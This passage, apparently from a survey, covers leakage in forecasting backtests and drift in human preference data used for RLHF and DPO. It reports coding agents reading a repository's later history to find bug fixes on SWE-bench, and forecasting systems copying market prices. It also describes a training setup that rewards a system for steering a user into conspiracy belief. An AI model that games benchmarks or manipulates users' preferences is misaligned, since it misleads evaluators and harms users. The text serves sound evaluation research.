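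A tester who writes questions after the event can also fix the wording without looking at the outcome. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, took many of their topics from calendars of upcoming announcements that were already public on the as-of date, 1 July 2026, and used a set rule to choose the thresholds for these. For example, one question asks whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. They acknowledge that the writers of some other questions could see the outcomes.

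### What a date filter lets through

People who use a model to forecast usually let it search the web first. In a backtest, the simplest way to do this is with a search engine's date filter, which should return only pages from before the as-of date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested Google's filter on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They collected about 100 pages per question, with the filter set to the day the question opened. A language model then graded each page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (reveals the answer).

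For 71% of the questions, at least one page scored 3 or 4, meaning it contained later information strong enough to support a confident guess. For 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81% and 55%.

Later information got into the pages in several ways:

- **Updated pages.** For a question from 2021 about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a database of missile tests. It first appeared in 2017, but its owners had added launches up to 2023.
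- **Sidebars.** For the same question, Google returned an article from 2016 whose text contained nothing new. Next to it, the site showed a list of related articles, including one about a launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page that gave 2020 as the date of its last update mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Checking the date on the page itself would not have caught this.
- **Silence.** One question asked whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. A timeline of the conflict ran to 2025 and listed no war, so a reader could infer the answer.

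The longer a page has been online, the more time its owners have had to change it. About 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

The percentages for whole questions depend heavily on the grader, because one wrongly graded page among 100 is enough to count a question as leaking. If the grader mistakenly gave 1% of clean pages a 3 or 4, 63% of questions with no leakage would count as leaking. El Lahib and colleagues compared the grader's scores with human scores on 134 pages and found exact agreement on 76%. However, they chose those pages to cover every grade, so the comparison does not show how often the grader flags an ordinary clean page.

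Their forecasting test shows that the leaked pages help. GPT-OSS-120B, which had also done the grading, forecast 93 questions from 2025.

| Pages the model received | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Only clean pages | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Only pages graded 3 or 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Only pages graded 4 | 2.6 | 0.129 |

The drop from 0.242 to 0.108 is larger than an ordinary backtest would show. El Lahib and colleagues used only questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, and they removed the clean pages that would normally dilute the leaked ones.

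Tao, Li and Fan (2026) ran a test with a better comparison in *ForecastGym*. In September 2026, they began recording what four commercial search services returned for 150 open questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, two sites where people bet on future events. Once the outcomes were known, they repeated some of the same searches for 60 of the questions, with the date filters on. They used a language model that had been given the outcomes to judge whether the results all but stated them, and used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to make forecasts from the results.

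| Search results | Questions with the outcome all but stated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded while the question was open | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, searched afterwards with date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, searched afterwards with date filter | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, searched afterwards with date filter | 43% | 0.194 |

Leakage is impossible in the first row. The 10% that the judge still found there comes mostly from facts that were already public, such as a film's review score that had already passed the threshold, and from the judge's mistakes. The filtered results are far above 10%, although the questions had closed only weeks before. The improvement in Brier score was not statistically significant for Serper, but it was for the other two. Leakage may be less severe on other subjects, because sports made up more than half of the collection and sites often replace the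 preview of a match with its result at the same address.

A stricter filter that dropped every undated page would lose most of the evidence, because only 37% of the pages that Tao and colleagues recorded had a date. Of those, 7% had a date later than the day of the search, typically because a match preview was given the date of the match.

### Old pages in today's order

Even if a tester could remove every sentence written after the as-of date, the search engine would still choose and rank the old pages using what its developers and users have learned since. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "wuhan", limiting results to before December 2018, and found the city's virology institute near the top, though few people outside the field had heard of it before the pandemic. A search for "October 7", limited to before 2022, returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, but one for "June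 18", the date of the Battle of Waterloo, returned nothing about a battle.

This order hints that something important happened and where, though it does not reveal how the event turned out. If a general query about a city returns five articles about a virology laboratory, the model has a reason to take epidemics more seriously.

Paleka and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so the examples do not show how common the problem is. *OWE-Bench* (2026) describes a more systematic test, in which search over stored pages slightly favoured research papers and software packages that became prominent after the cutoff. The bias was about as large as in live search, so storing old pages does not remove it if a modern search engine ranks them.

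One remedy is to rank pages by word counts. Wang and colleagues use BM25, a formula that scores a page by how often the search terms appear in it and how rare those terms are elsewhere. They calculate rarity from pages that predate the as-of date, so nothing later can affect the ranking. The drawback is a cruder search. When Tao and colleagues gave Gemini only the recorded pages that BM25 selected, its final forecasts were worse, with a Brier score of 0.249 compared with 0.227 when it read all of them.

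### Frozen copies and filtered searches

The safest evidence is a copy of the web made before the outcome existed. Liptay and colleagues built their backtest this way. It has 1,417 questions, asked in October 2025 and resolved by December, with about 10,100 stored web pages for each question. Agents can search and read these pages but cannot reach the live web. Every agent works with the same collection, no matter when it runs.

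Such a collection has to be made in advance, because nobody can copy last October's web now. It also limits the agent to what somebody thought to save. That limit can matter a great deal, since Tao and colleagues found that the four search services returned largely different pages for the same questions, with four in five web addresses coming from only one service. A frozen copy also has no effect on what the model has already learned in training. When Liptay and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.7, whose training cutoff is January 2026, its forecasts seemed to use information from after October 2025.

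The alternative is to search the live web and filter the results. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a system in which a language model checks every search result and page before the agent sees it. The checker is given the question and the correct answer, and it removes anything that is too recent or reveals the outcome.

A filter like this can also remove legitimate evidence. Wang and colleagues cite a case in which the checker withheld a forecast of an award nomination because it matched the outcome, even though the forecast was published two days before the announcement and a real forecaster could have read it. If a filter removes only the old predictions that came true, the remaining evidence points away from the answer, and the evaluation understates the agent's ability.

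Filtering can make an agent look better too. Suppose a newspaper article from February 2024 quotes a finance minister who rules out a recession, and the editors add a note in 2025 saying that one followed. A filter that rejects the updated page also removes the minister's assurance, which would have misled some forecasters at the time. Paleka and colleagues warn that removing such evidence can help a model.

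Wang and colleagues try to avoid the first of these errors by hiding the question and its answer from their checker, which assesses only whether the text was public before the as-of date. It rejects pages whose timing is unclear, including some legitimate ones. They combine the filtered pages with an archive of about 20 million news pages copied before July 2026. The checker withheld 16% of the 302,561 pages it processed. They rechecked a sample of 3,087 pages with more computation and found 14 that had passed the first time despite containing later information. That is about 0.5%, so an agent that sees 100 pages per question would encounter roughly one such page every two questions. Most of these pages would probably be irrelevant to the answer.

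Comparing the forecasts with market prices from the as-of date provides a rough check of the setup. *OWE-Bench* makes this comparison for 150 resolved Polymarket questions. With stored pages, a model matched the market's Brier score, but with only a date filter, it beat the market by 0.052. A margin that large is suspicious, because many traders stand to profit from spotting a wrong price.

However, matching the market's score shows that the evidence is free of leakage only if a model without leaked information would also have matched it. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the leading agents did about as well as the market on 54 questions, and the best three did slightly better. In ForecastGym, where leakage through search was impossible, four models did worse than the market, with final Brier scores of 0.217 to 0.244 against the market's 0.176. This contrast does not show that the first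 set of agents benefited from leakage, because the questions were different and the models in ForecastGym had to work from pages that somebody else's queries had found. It does mean that nobody knows yet how well a model should score without leakage.

### Coding tests that contain the solution

In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, an agent receives a real software project as it stood before someone fixed a bug, and has to fix that bug. Programmers keep such projects in repositories, which store every past version along with a description of each change. If the tester copies a repository today and sets it back to an earlier version, the copy may still contain the later changes, including the fix.

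According to mustaphah, in *SWE Bench Verified Evaluation Loopholes Allow Agents to Access Future Repository State*, agents could look up this later history, which sometimes contained the solution or detailed directions for reaching it. The benchmark's maintainers replied that their code for hiding the history had proved insufficient and that they had corrected it. They added that only more recent models seemed to have used the gap. If so, the gap would have inflated both those models' scores and their apparent progress over older models.

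Cursor, a company that sells a code editor, deletes the stored history before the agent starts and restores it only for scoring. It also blocks internet access, except for downloads of software packages, because the fix is usually public on the web. Cursor re-ran two related benchmarks under these rules and reports a growing gap between the strict and the standard scores. Part of the gap may come from losing access to documentation rather than to the fix, since programmers also work less well without documentation. Cursor also has an interest in the result, because it promotes its own benchmark, built from private projects, as a way to avoid the problem.

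*OWE-Bench* allows searches only of pages from before the cutoff. In a check, one of 300 search sessions on code libraries and three of 300 on research papers returned content that was too recent or had no clear date.

### Asking before anyone knows

These precautions are unnecessary if nobody knows the answer when the model makes its forecast. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built on this principle, with 1,000 questions that a program generates and regularly updates. About half the questions in each round come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The rest, called dataset questions, are generated from templates and published statistics. An example is whether a share price will have risen by a certain date. For comparison, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public answered 200 of the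 questions in 2024.

The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier comparison, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave GPT-4.5, then the best model, a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. It projected that models would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, the institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that models had probably caught up. A system from Cassi AI led the ranking and was ahead of the superforecasters on market questions.

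The statistical case for parity rests on tests that found no significant difference between the AI systems and the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and about 0.15 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. But a real difference could also go undetected if there is too little data, and the superforecasters' score on market questions is based on only 57 resolved questions.

The superforecasters also made all their forecasts in July 2024, whereas the systems now answer questions from 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving systems are being compared with two-year-old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells the services of superforecasters, so it has a stake in the argument, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

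Metaculus runs a live test in which people and programs answer the same questions at nearly the same time. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 forecasting programs, or bots, competed on 297 questions between January and April 2026. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so that luck on the shared ones could not influence the choice, and combined their forecasts into one. It did the same with the professionals' forecasts. For a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes", the score is

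100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

The bots averaged −1.25 over the 99 questions, about what they would score by giving a probability of 0.79 where the professionals gave 0.80. The 95% confidence interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the difference is not statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had averaged −20, equivalent to giving 0.655 where the professionals gave 0.80.

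This is better evidence of near-parity than the ForecastBench result, because both sides faced the same questions in the same weeks. But it applies only to combined forecasts, since nine of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot. The professionals also had three days to forecast, while the bots forecast in the last hour and a half of that period, so the bots could have had slightly newer information.

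### Copied forecasts

A live test rules out leaked answers, but a model can still copy other people's forecasts. If a question is also trading on a prediction market, a model that finds the price can submit it and do as well as the crowd without any forecasting skill. Paleka and colleagues call a claim that models match human forecasters circular when the models could have read the human forecasts.

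Models in ForecastBench's main ranking do not have to search, because the question comes with the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) used the benchmark's published data to calculate how much the price raises scores. ForecastBench converts Brier scores into an index on which 100 is perfect and a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 50. Its own baseline models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price as the forecast would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters, who had also seen the price, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

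Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the price they had been shown, and that none did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. The first figure overstates how badly the entries did, because the tests score them against the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which is more accurate than the older price in the question. An entry that only copied the older price would also tend to fall short. Even so, 204 of the 273 entries in the ranking, about three-quarters, scored no better than they would have by copying the older price.

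Two good forecasters often agree, so a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove that a system copied it. A score well above what copying would earn is evidence that the system adds something. Paleka and colleagues therefore suggest giving every model the crowd's forecast and measuring only the improvement on it. Other testers hide human forecasts. Metaculus kept the professionals' forecasts private, and Tao and colleagues removed pages that showed the market price. Hiding forecasts works only to the extent that the tester can find every copy, and a bot in the Metaculus tournament could still look for similar questions on public sites.

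### Ten questions that depend on one election

Outcomes in the same period often have a common cause, which can put a reckless forecaster at the top of a ranking. Suppose a test has ten questions, each about whether a government will adopt a particular policy next year. Candidates A and B each have a 50% chance of winning the election, and each policy has a 90% chance of adoption if A wins and a 10% chance if B wins.

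An honest model gives each policy a probability of 0.5. A gambling model assumes that A will win and gives each one 0.9. Their expected Brier scores are:

| | If A wins | If B wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gambling model | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

The gambling model is much worse on average, and it beats the honest one in a particular test only if at least eight of the ten policies go through. The chance of that is 93% if A wins, so it is about 46% before the election. If each question depended on a separate election, the chance would be about 5%. Ten questions with one common cause therefore protect against luck hardly better than a single question.

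In a ranking of many models, some will probably lean towards A and others towards B. Whoever wins, the top model will probably be one that guessed right, and its score will exaggerate its skill. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a human forecasting contest who admitted to shaping his answers to maximise his chance of coming first. They found no clear evidence that language models do this, but the same effect can occur without any strategy if a model's bias happens to match that year's outcomes.

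Adding more questions about the same year does not solve the problem. Paleka and colleagues recommend several test periods with separate as-of dates, so that the outcome of any one election is still uncertain in only one of them. Metaculus gives less weight to some questions whose outcomes may be linked, and Tao and colleagues allow only one question per event. Neither the weighting nor the limit helps when something like a pandemic affects almost every question at once.

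### Different dates and long waits

Models that enter a live test at different times answer different questions, and some periods are easier to forecast than others. ForecastBench corrects for this on market questions by subtracting the market's Brier score from the forecaster's score on the same questions. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on their 57 questions and the market had 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. The adjustment assumes that beating the market is equally hard on easy and difficult questions. Dominus found that forecasters generally do better relative to the market when the market is unsure, but correcting for this hardly changes the superforecasters' score.

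The published index adds a further complication. It is

100 × (1 − √(C + a))

where a is the adjusted score and C is the market's average Brier score over all resolved market questions. Between April and August 2026, C rose from 0.056 to 0.077 because the newly resolved questions were harder. The superforecasters' index therefore fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. A comparison between one model's index from April and another's from August would be meaningless, while their adjusted scores could be compared.

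The most obvious drawback of a live test is the wait. A backtest returns its scores the same day, but a system appears in ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after submission, and a provisional ranking based on dataset questions takes about ten days. A developer who wants to try 20 versions of a system one after another, waiting for the main ranking each time, would need almost three years.

For long-range questions, the wait for an answer is too long to be practical. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons. All the questions in the Metaculus tournament resolved within about five months, and those in ForecastGym closed within two weeks. Systems that do well on such questions may not do as well on forecasts several years ahead.

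Scoring long-range questions as they resolve would cause the same problem as the question about Sudan. Suppose a tester asks whether each of 100 events will happen within five years, and each has a 10% chance. After one year, about two have happened, and only those questions have answers. A model that correctly gave each event a probability of 0.1 would have a Brier score of 0.81 on them. After five years, when about ten events have happened and 90 have not, its score on all 100 would be about 0.09. The tester therefore has to wait until the deadline to score any of the questions, even those whose answers are already known.

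Backtests are becoming less useful for measuring long-range forecasting. Their questions must resolve between the model's training cutoff and the present, and Paleka and colleagues found that developers are releasing models sooner and sooner after their cutoffs. If a model's cutoff was six months ago, neither a backtest nor a test that waits for the answers can yet measure how well the model forecasts a year ahead.

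## Learned preferences when people change their minds

Some training data records people's preferences rather than outcomes such as whether a loan defaulted. For example, developers of language models show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. These judgements can also go out of date, and no later event shows whether an old one still holds. *Preference drift* is a change over time in what people prefer that makes old judgements misleading about current ones.

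### From comparisons to a reward

The usual method gives every answer a score, its *reward*, and assumes that people tend to choose the answer with the higher one. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns the difference between two rewards into a probability. For a prompt x and two answers a and a′,

P(a beats a′) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, a′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

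If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. If answer *a*'s reward is higher by 1.1, its chance is 75%. Nobody can observe the rewards, so the developer looks for the values that make the recorded choices most probable. If 60 of 80 people choose *a*, the best-fitting difference is 1.1. The developer then trains the language model to give answers with high rewards, which is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A newer method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

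The formula doesn't include dates, so if people preferred one answer in 2023 and the other in 2026, the fitted model treats the disagreement as chance. The formula doesn't include the judge either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that when groups differ, this kind of training can act as a hidden social welfare function, meaning a rule for weighing people's interests that nobody openly chose. A single scale of rewards also can't represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that researchers have found such cycles in human data.

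### The argument from past choices

Anyone who trains a model on old comparisons in order to please future users relies on four premises:

1. Each choice revealed a preference.
2. The preference persists until people use the model.
3. The users are the same people as the judges, or people like them.
4. Using the model does not change what people prefer.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested how well a single choice reveals a preference by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The 404 people in the analysis completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, with 60 comparisons per session. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to these about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several advantages over the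 other. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had already questioned the assumption that people's answers are stable, in a study with fewer than 50 participants.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes are not just random noise, partly because they were more common on difficult cases. But the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same pattern for people whose preferences never change. When two rewards are almost equal, the probability of choosing either option is close to 50%, so the same person will often give different answers when asked again. Someone with a fixed 85% chance of choosing one patient would choose the other 15% of the time.

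The way the answers varied over time is better evidence of real change. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and two models of the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was only −0.12. For the 153 people with the least stable answers, a model's errors also grew with the number of comparisons since its training, in three of four tests. Constant noise would keep the errors high without making them grow. Increasing tiredness could make them grow, however, and the study lasted only days, so it can't show how preferences change over years.

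A sincere choice can also be a poor guide to what the person will like later. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment with chatbots that either sought a relationship with the user or avoided one. People found the relationship-seeking chatbots more engaging by 11 percentage points in the first conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month. The paper concludes that short-term judgements, like those developers typically use for training, overestimate long-term approval of such behaviour. For this reason, *Long-term Measurements* (2026) calls for preference datasets with longer time horizons. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting one judgement at the time of the conversation and another after a related event. For instance, someone who asked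 for advice on a job interview could judge the advice again after the interview.

### Harsher judges of unchanged models

The largest body of evidence on whether judgements persist comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and choose one, call a tie, or say that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair. It rose in each of 14 pairs that voters saw often in both years, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

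Both existing voters and newcomers contributed to the rise. Among 24,508 voters who voted over a span of at least a month, the share grew by 1.90 points a month. New voters were also harsher on their first vote the later they arrived, by 1.25 points a month. The site identifies voters by network address, so some may be several people in one household or office. The released data also lacks the text of the prompts. Chen and colleagues controlled for each prompt's language, topic and difficulty labels, but people may have asked harder questions within the same categories.

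The ranking of the models was more stable than the verdicts on their quality. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change. This favours Bradley-Terry training, which uses only the choice between two answers. A developer who trains on separate "good" and "bad" verdicts mixes a lenient standard from 2023 with a stricter one from 2024. Some comparative preferences may still have changed without affecting the average. For example, a growing taste for short answers could help the stronger model in one pair and hurt it in another.

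If the standard changes equally for all models, a developer can measure the change on unchanged models and subtract it. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's harshness from pairs that did not include the model being evaluated. Subtracting this estimate reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

Judges can also become more favorable over time. In every version of the experiment in *Tailored to you* (2026), people who used a chatbot over several sessions rated it as increasingly competent and useful. They may have learned to use it better, which Arena voters have less chance to do because they see two unnamed models each time. A developer therefore can't assume that ratings will drift in the same direction in different settings.

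### Discounting old judgements

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted DPO to preferences that change. They applied the exponential discounting that other researchers use for ageing data, in four steps:

1. Give the reward a date. The probability that a beats a′ at time t becomes σ(r(x, a, t) − r(x, a′, t)).
2. Aim for the reward at the present time, T. Fit every judgement as if it were about the present, but multiply its contribution by γ^(T−t−1), where γ is the discount factor and t is the date of the judgement. The newest judgements date from T − 1 and get a weight of 1. The quantity to minimise is −Σ γ^(T−t−1) log σ(r(x, a, T) − r(x, a′, T)), where a is the answer that the judge preferred.
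3. Express the reward through the language model. RLHF maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, of strength τ, for moving away from a reference model. If π(a|x) is the probability that the best model under this rule gives to answer a, and π_ref(a|x) is the reference model's probability, then r(x, a, T) = τ log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + τ log Z(x). The last term depends on the prompt but not on the answer.
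4. Insert this into step 2. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the terms with Z(x) cancel.

The result is the objective of *non-stationary DPO*, or NS-DPO:

L(π) = −Σ γ^(T−t−1) log σ(τ log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) − τ log(π(a′|x)/π_ref(a′|x)))

With γ = 1, this is ordinary DPO. The discount in step 2 is an added assumption about how informative an old judgement still is. It doesn't follow from the dated formula in step 1, because that formula allows the reward to change in any way.

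In a hypothetical example, someone asks how to travel between two cities. Answer A recommends flying, and answer B recommends the train. The developer has 60 judgements for A, all from 20 steps ago, and 20 fresh ones for B.

| Discount factor | Weight of the votes for A | Weight of the votes for B | Fitted chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| 0.95 | 21.5 | 20 | 52% |
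| 0.9 | 7.3 | 20 | 27% |

Flying and taking the train tie at about 0.947. Above that value, the developer trains the model to recommend flying, and below it, the developer trains the model to recommend rail. The 80 votes are the same in every row, so the recommendation depends on the developer's estimate of how fast preferences change.

The theory gives a formula for the discount factor, but it needs the same estimate. Son and colleagues assume a known upper limit B on the total change in the true preferences over T steps. For a simplified class of models with d parameters, they recommend

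γ = 1 − √(B/(dT))

With eight parameters and 100 steps, a limit of 2 gives 0.95 and a limit of 8 gives 0.9. A developer who is unsure by a factor of four about the amount of drift could therefore justify either answer to the travel question. Drift also makes extra data less useful. Under the paper's bound, halving the shortfall in reward takes about 16 times as many judgements, against four times for standard methods when preferences are fixed.

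### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on Llama 2, an open model from 2023 with seven billion parameters. They measured how often the trained model ranked the currently preferred answer first, where guessing would be right half the time. They created the drift themselves, in three ways:

- **Switching the judge.** One automatic scoring model, PairRM, chose between the answers up to a certain step, and another, ArmoRM, did so afterwards.
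- **Moving between countries.** The preferences started as those of survey respondents in the United States and gradually became those of respondents in Germany, Japan or Brazil.
- **Switching the goal.** The labels first rewarded helpfulness and later safety.

In the tests between countries, NS-DPO was right over 60% of the time and ordinary DPO about 55%. When a sudden switch reversed most of the labels shortly before the present, the gap reached 20 points. Without drift, the two methods did equally well. Adding the time step to each prompt hardly helped ordinary DPO. This suggests that date labels may not help much, although the models were tested on step 101 and the training data ended at step 100.

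These tests show that discounting works when new judgements contradict old ones and the new ones are right by definition. They don't show that real preferences change this way. Some of the simulated switches reversed 90% or more of the labels, whereas the kidney study found inconsistent answers 6% to 20% of the time, partly because of noise. In the test that switched from helpfulness to safety, the researchers calculated the discount factor from the step at which they had made the switch, which gives 0.91 for step 51 and 0.76 for step 81. A developer with real data would first have to find out whether and when a change had happened. In the other two tests, the researchers used 0.95 throughout, so those results didn't rely on knowing when the switch happened.

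Moving from American to Japanese opinions is not preference drift in the ordinary sense either, because the later answers came from different people and nobody in the data changed their mind.

### Five reasons for a different answer

In the travel example, the fresh votes for the train could have several causes, and discounting suits only some of them.

| What changed | Example | Effect of discounting |
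|---|---|---|
| The preference | The same people now care more about emissions | Helps if the change lasts |
| The facts | A new line has halved the train journey | Helps here, but weakens good judgements about other routes |
| The judges | The earlier judges were American and the new ones are French | Helps only if the users resemble the new judges |
| The instructions | The developer now tells judges to favour low-emission travel | Leaves some weight on answers to the old question |
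| Nothing (noise) | Some judges clicked in a hurry | Harms, because fewer judgements carry the weight |

Noise alone can't explain 20 recent votes in a row for B. If 75% of people still preferred A and judged independently, the chance of that would be about one in a trillion. The chance of three in a row would be one in 64, so it would happen often in a dataset with thousands of questions. Heavily discounting older votes would then produce many recommendations based on chance.

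The other causes have better remedies than a single discount factor. After a new railway line opens, the developer can ask people to judge the affected answers again and keep the rest at full weight. If the judges now come from another country, the developer can weight each group of judges by its share of the users, as in importance weighting. When the instructions change, the developer knows the date of the change and can remove the earlier judgements that depended on the old instructions while keeping the others.

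Keswani and colleagues make a similar distinction, considering reweighting appropriate for legitimate changes of mind and methods that tolerate noisy labels appropriate for random ones. The two are hard to tell apart in their data. Many participants relied on fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are the better guide, or they may have become tired, in which case the earlier ones are. The researchers conclude that developers can't settle this from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

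Study design can still narrow down the causes of disagreement. Repeating a comparison within one session gives an estimate of noise, because few people change their values within the hour. Disagreement between sessions beyond that level suggests a change in the person or the circumstances. Following the same judges over time shows whether people changed their minds or the pool of judges changed, which is how Chen and colleagues showed that both happened. A developer could also include the same set of comparisons in every batch, with the same instructions, to see how the standard shifts.

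### When the system changes the preference

All this assumes that preferences change for reasons outside the system. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people who had shared their emotions with an AI were significantly more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They made that choice immediately afterwards, so the effect may have been brief. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which includes a three-week experiment, reports the effect named in its title. If such effects last, the judgements a developer collects next year will partly reflect the model people used this year.

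*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how training can reward a system for changing people's preferences. In one example, a system can either show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first one scores −100 by his own judgement. It also makes him a believer, so each later one scores 100 by his new preferences. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. If training maximises this total over three or more steps, the best strategy is to convert him, and the records will then show a satisfied user.

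Limiting the system to short-term rewards removes this incentive but can create others. A system that maximises only the next click has no incentive to carry out a plan that takes several steps. It may still recommend clickbait, because the user loses trust only after the click. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of time horizon prevents all unwanted influence.

Retraining on recent judgements may not correct the problem, since Bob now asks for more conspiracy theories. Giving older judgements less weight can make it worse. If the influence on Bob grows with use, it has affected his recent judgements most, and the older ones are the best record of what he wanted beforehand. A developer who sees only the dates and the choices can't tell whether Bob was influenced or changed his mind by himself.

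### A loop between users and models

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied what happens when this cycle repeats across a population. They define *lock-in* as a state in which a set of ideas becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. In their mathematical model, each person has private evidence about a quantity and consults the same language model, which learns from everyone's beliefs. People treat the language model as an independent source, although its answer already contains their own opinion, so they count their own evidence twice. The language model then learns from the resulting overconfidence and passes it on.

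The outcome depends on how much weight each side gives to the other. Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the model gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the model's. If

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

the population is certain to settle on a false value, even though everyone continues to receive accurate evidence. Below that threshold, beliefs converge on the truth. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough, so Qiu and colleagues regard the condition as fairly weak.

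That conclusion assumes that the weight the model gives each person doesn't depend on how many people there are. If the model averages its users, each one's weight is 1/(N − 1), and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1. Lock-in would then require people to trust the model more than their own judgement. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that trust in each individual tends to fall as the group grows, so the condition doesn't automatically hold for large populations.

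They also simulated the loop with 100 small language models, each with an opinion on a political or social question. The models repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised their opinions. On all four questions, the models' opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can produce lock-in among language models told to trust an authority, but people may update their beliefs differently.

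The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with OpenAI's models over about a year. In messages about morality, politics and religion, the variety of ideas fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend in variety turned downwards when new versions came out, which fits the lock-in hypothesis if those versions had learned from recent users. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. They describe the evidence as preliminary and do not know why the drops occurred. They also name factors that counteract lock-in, such as fact-checking and abilities that models acquire without learning from people.

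### Whose preferences, and from when

A developer who knew exactly how a person's preferences change would still have to decide which of them to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant must either override what she wants now or defeat the purpose of her earlier request.

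The main answers in the dispute, as Carroll and colleagues present them, are these:

| Preferences that count | Argument for them | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Changing the person's mind earns no direct reward | The person can't outgrow them |
| Current, at each moment | The person living through the moment should judge it | Converting Bob pays off |
| Final | People often judge better in hindsight | Any influence that ends in approval counts as success |
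| Those the person would have reached without the system | They leave room for natural change | Nobody can observe them, and they give no credit for good influence |
| Considered, for example after correcting biases | They exclude preferences that rest on mistakes | Someone has to decide which corrections count |

Relying on initial preferences causes problems even without lock-in. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial preference would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

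Existing methods already reflect positions in this dispute, often implicitly. Carroll and colleagues regard recommender systems that maximise clicks as serving current preferences, and standard RLHF as closer to serving final ones, because people judge an answer after reading it, which can reward flattery. Son and colleagues place NS-DPO between two of the positions. It treats the preferences held at training time as the right ones, but people use the model later, when those preferences have become initial ones.

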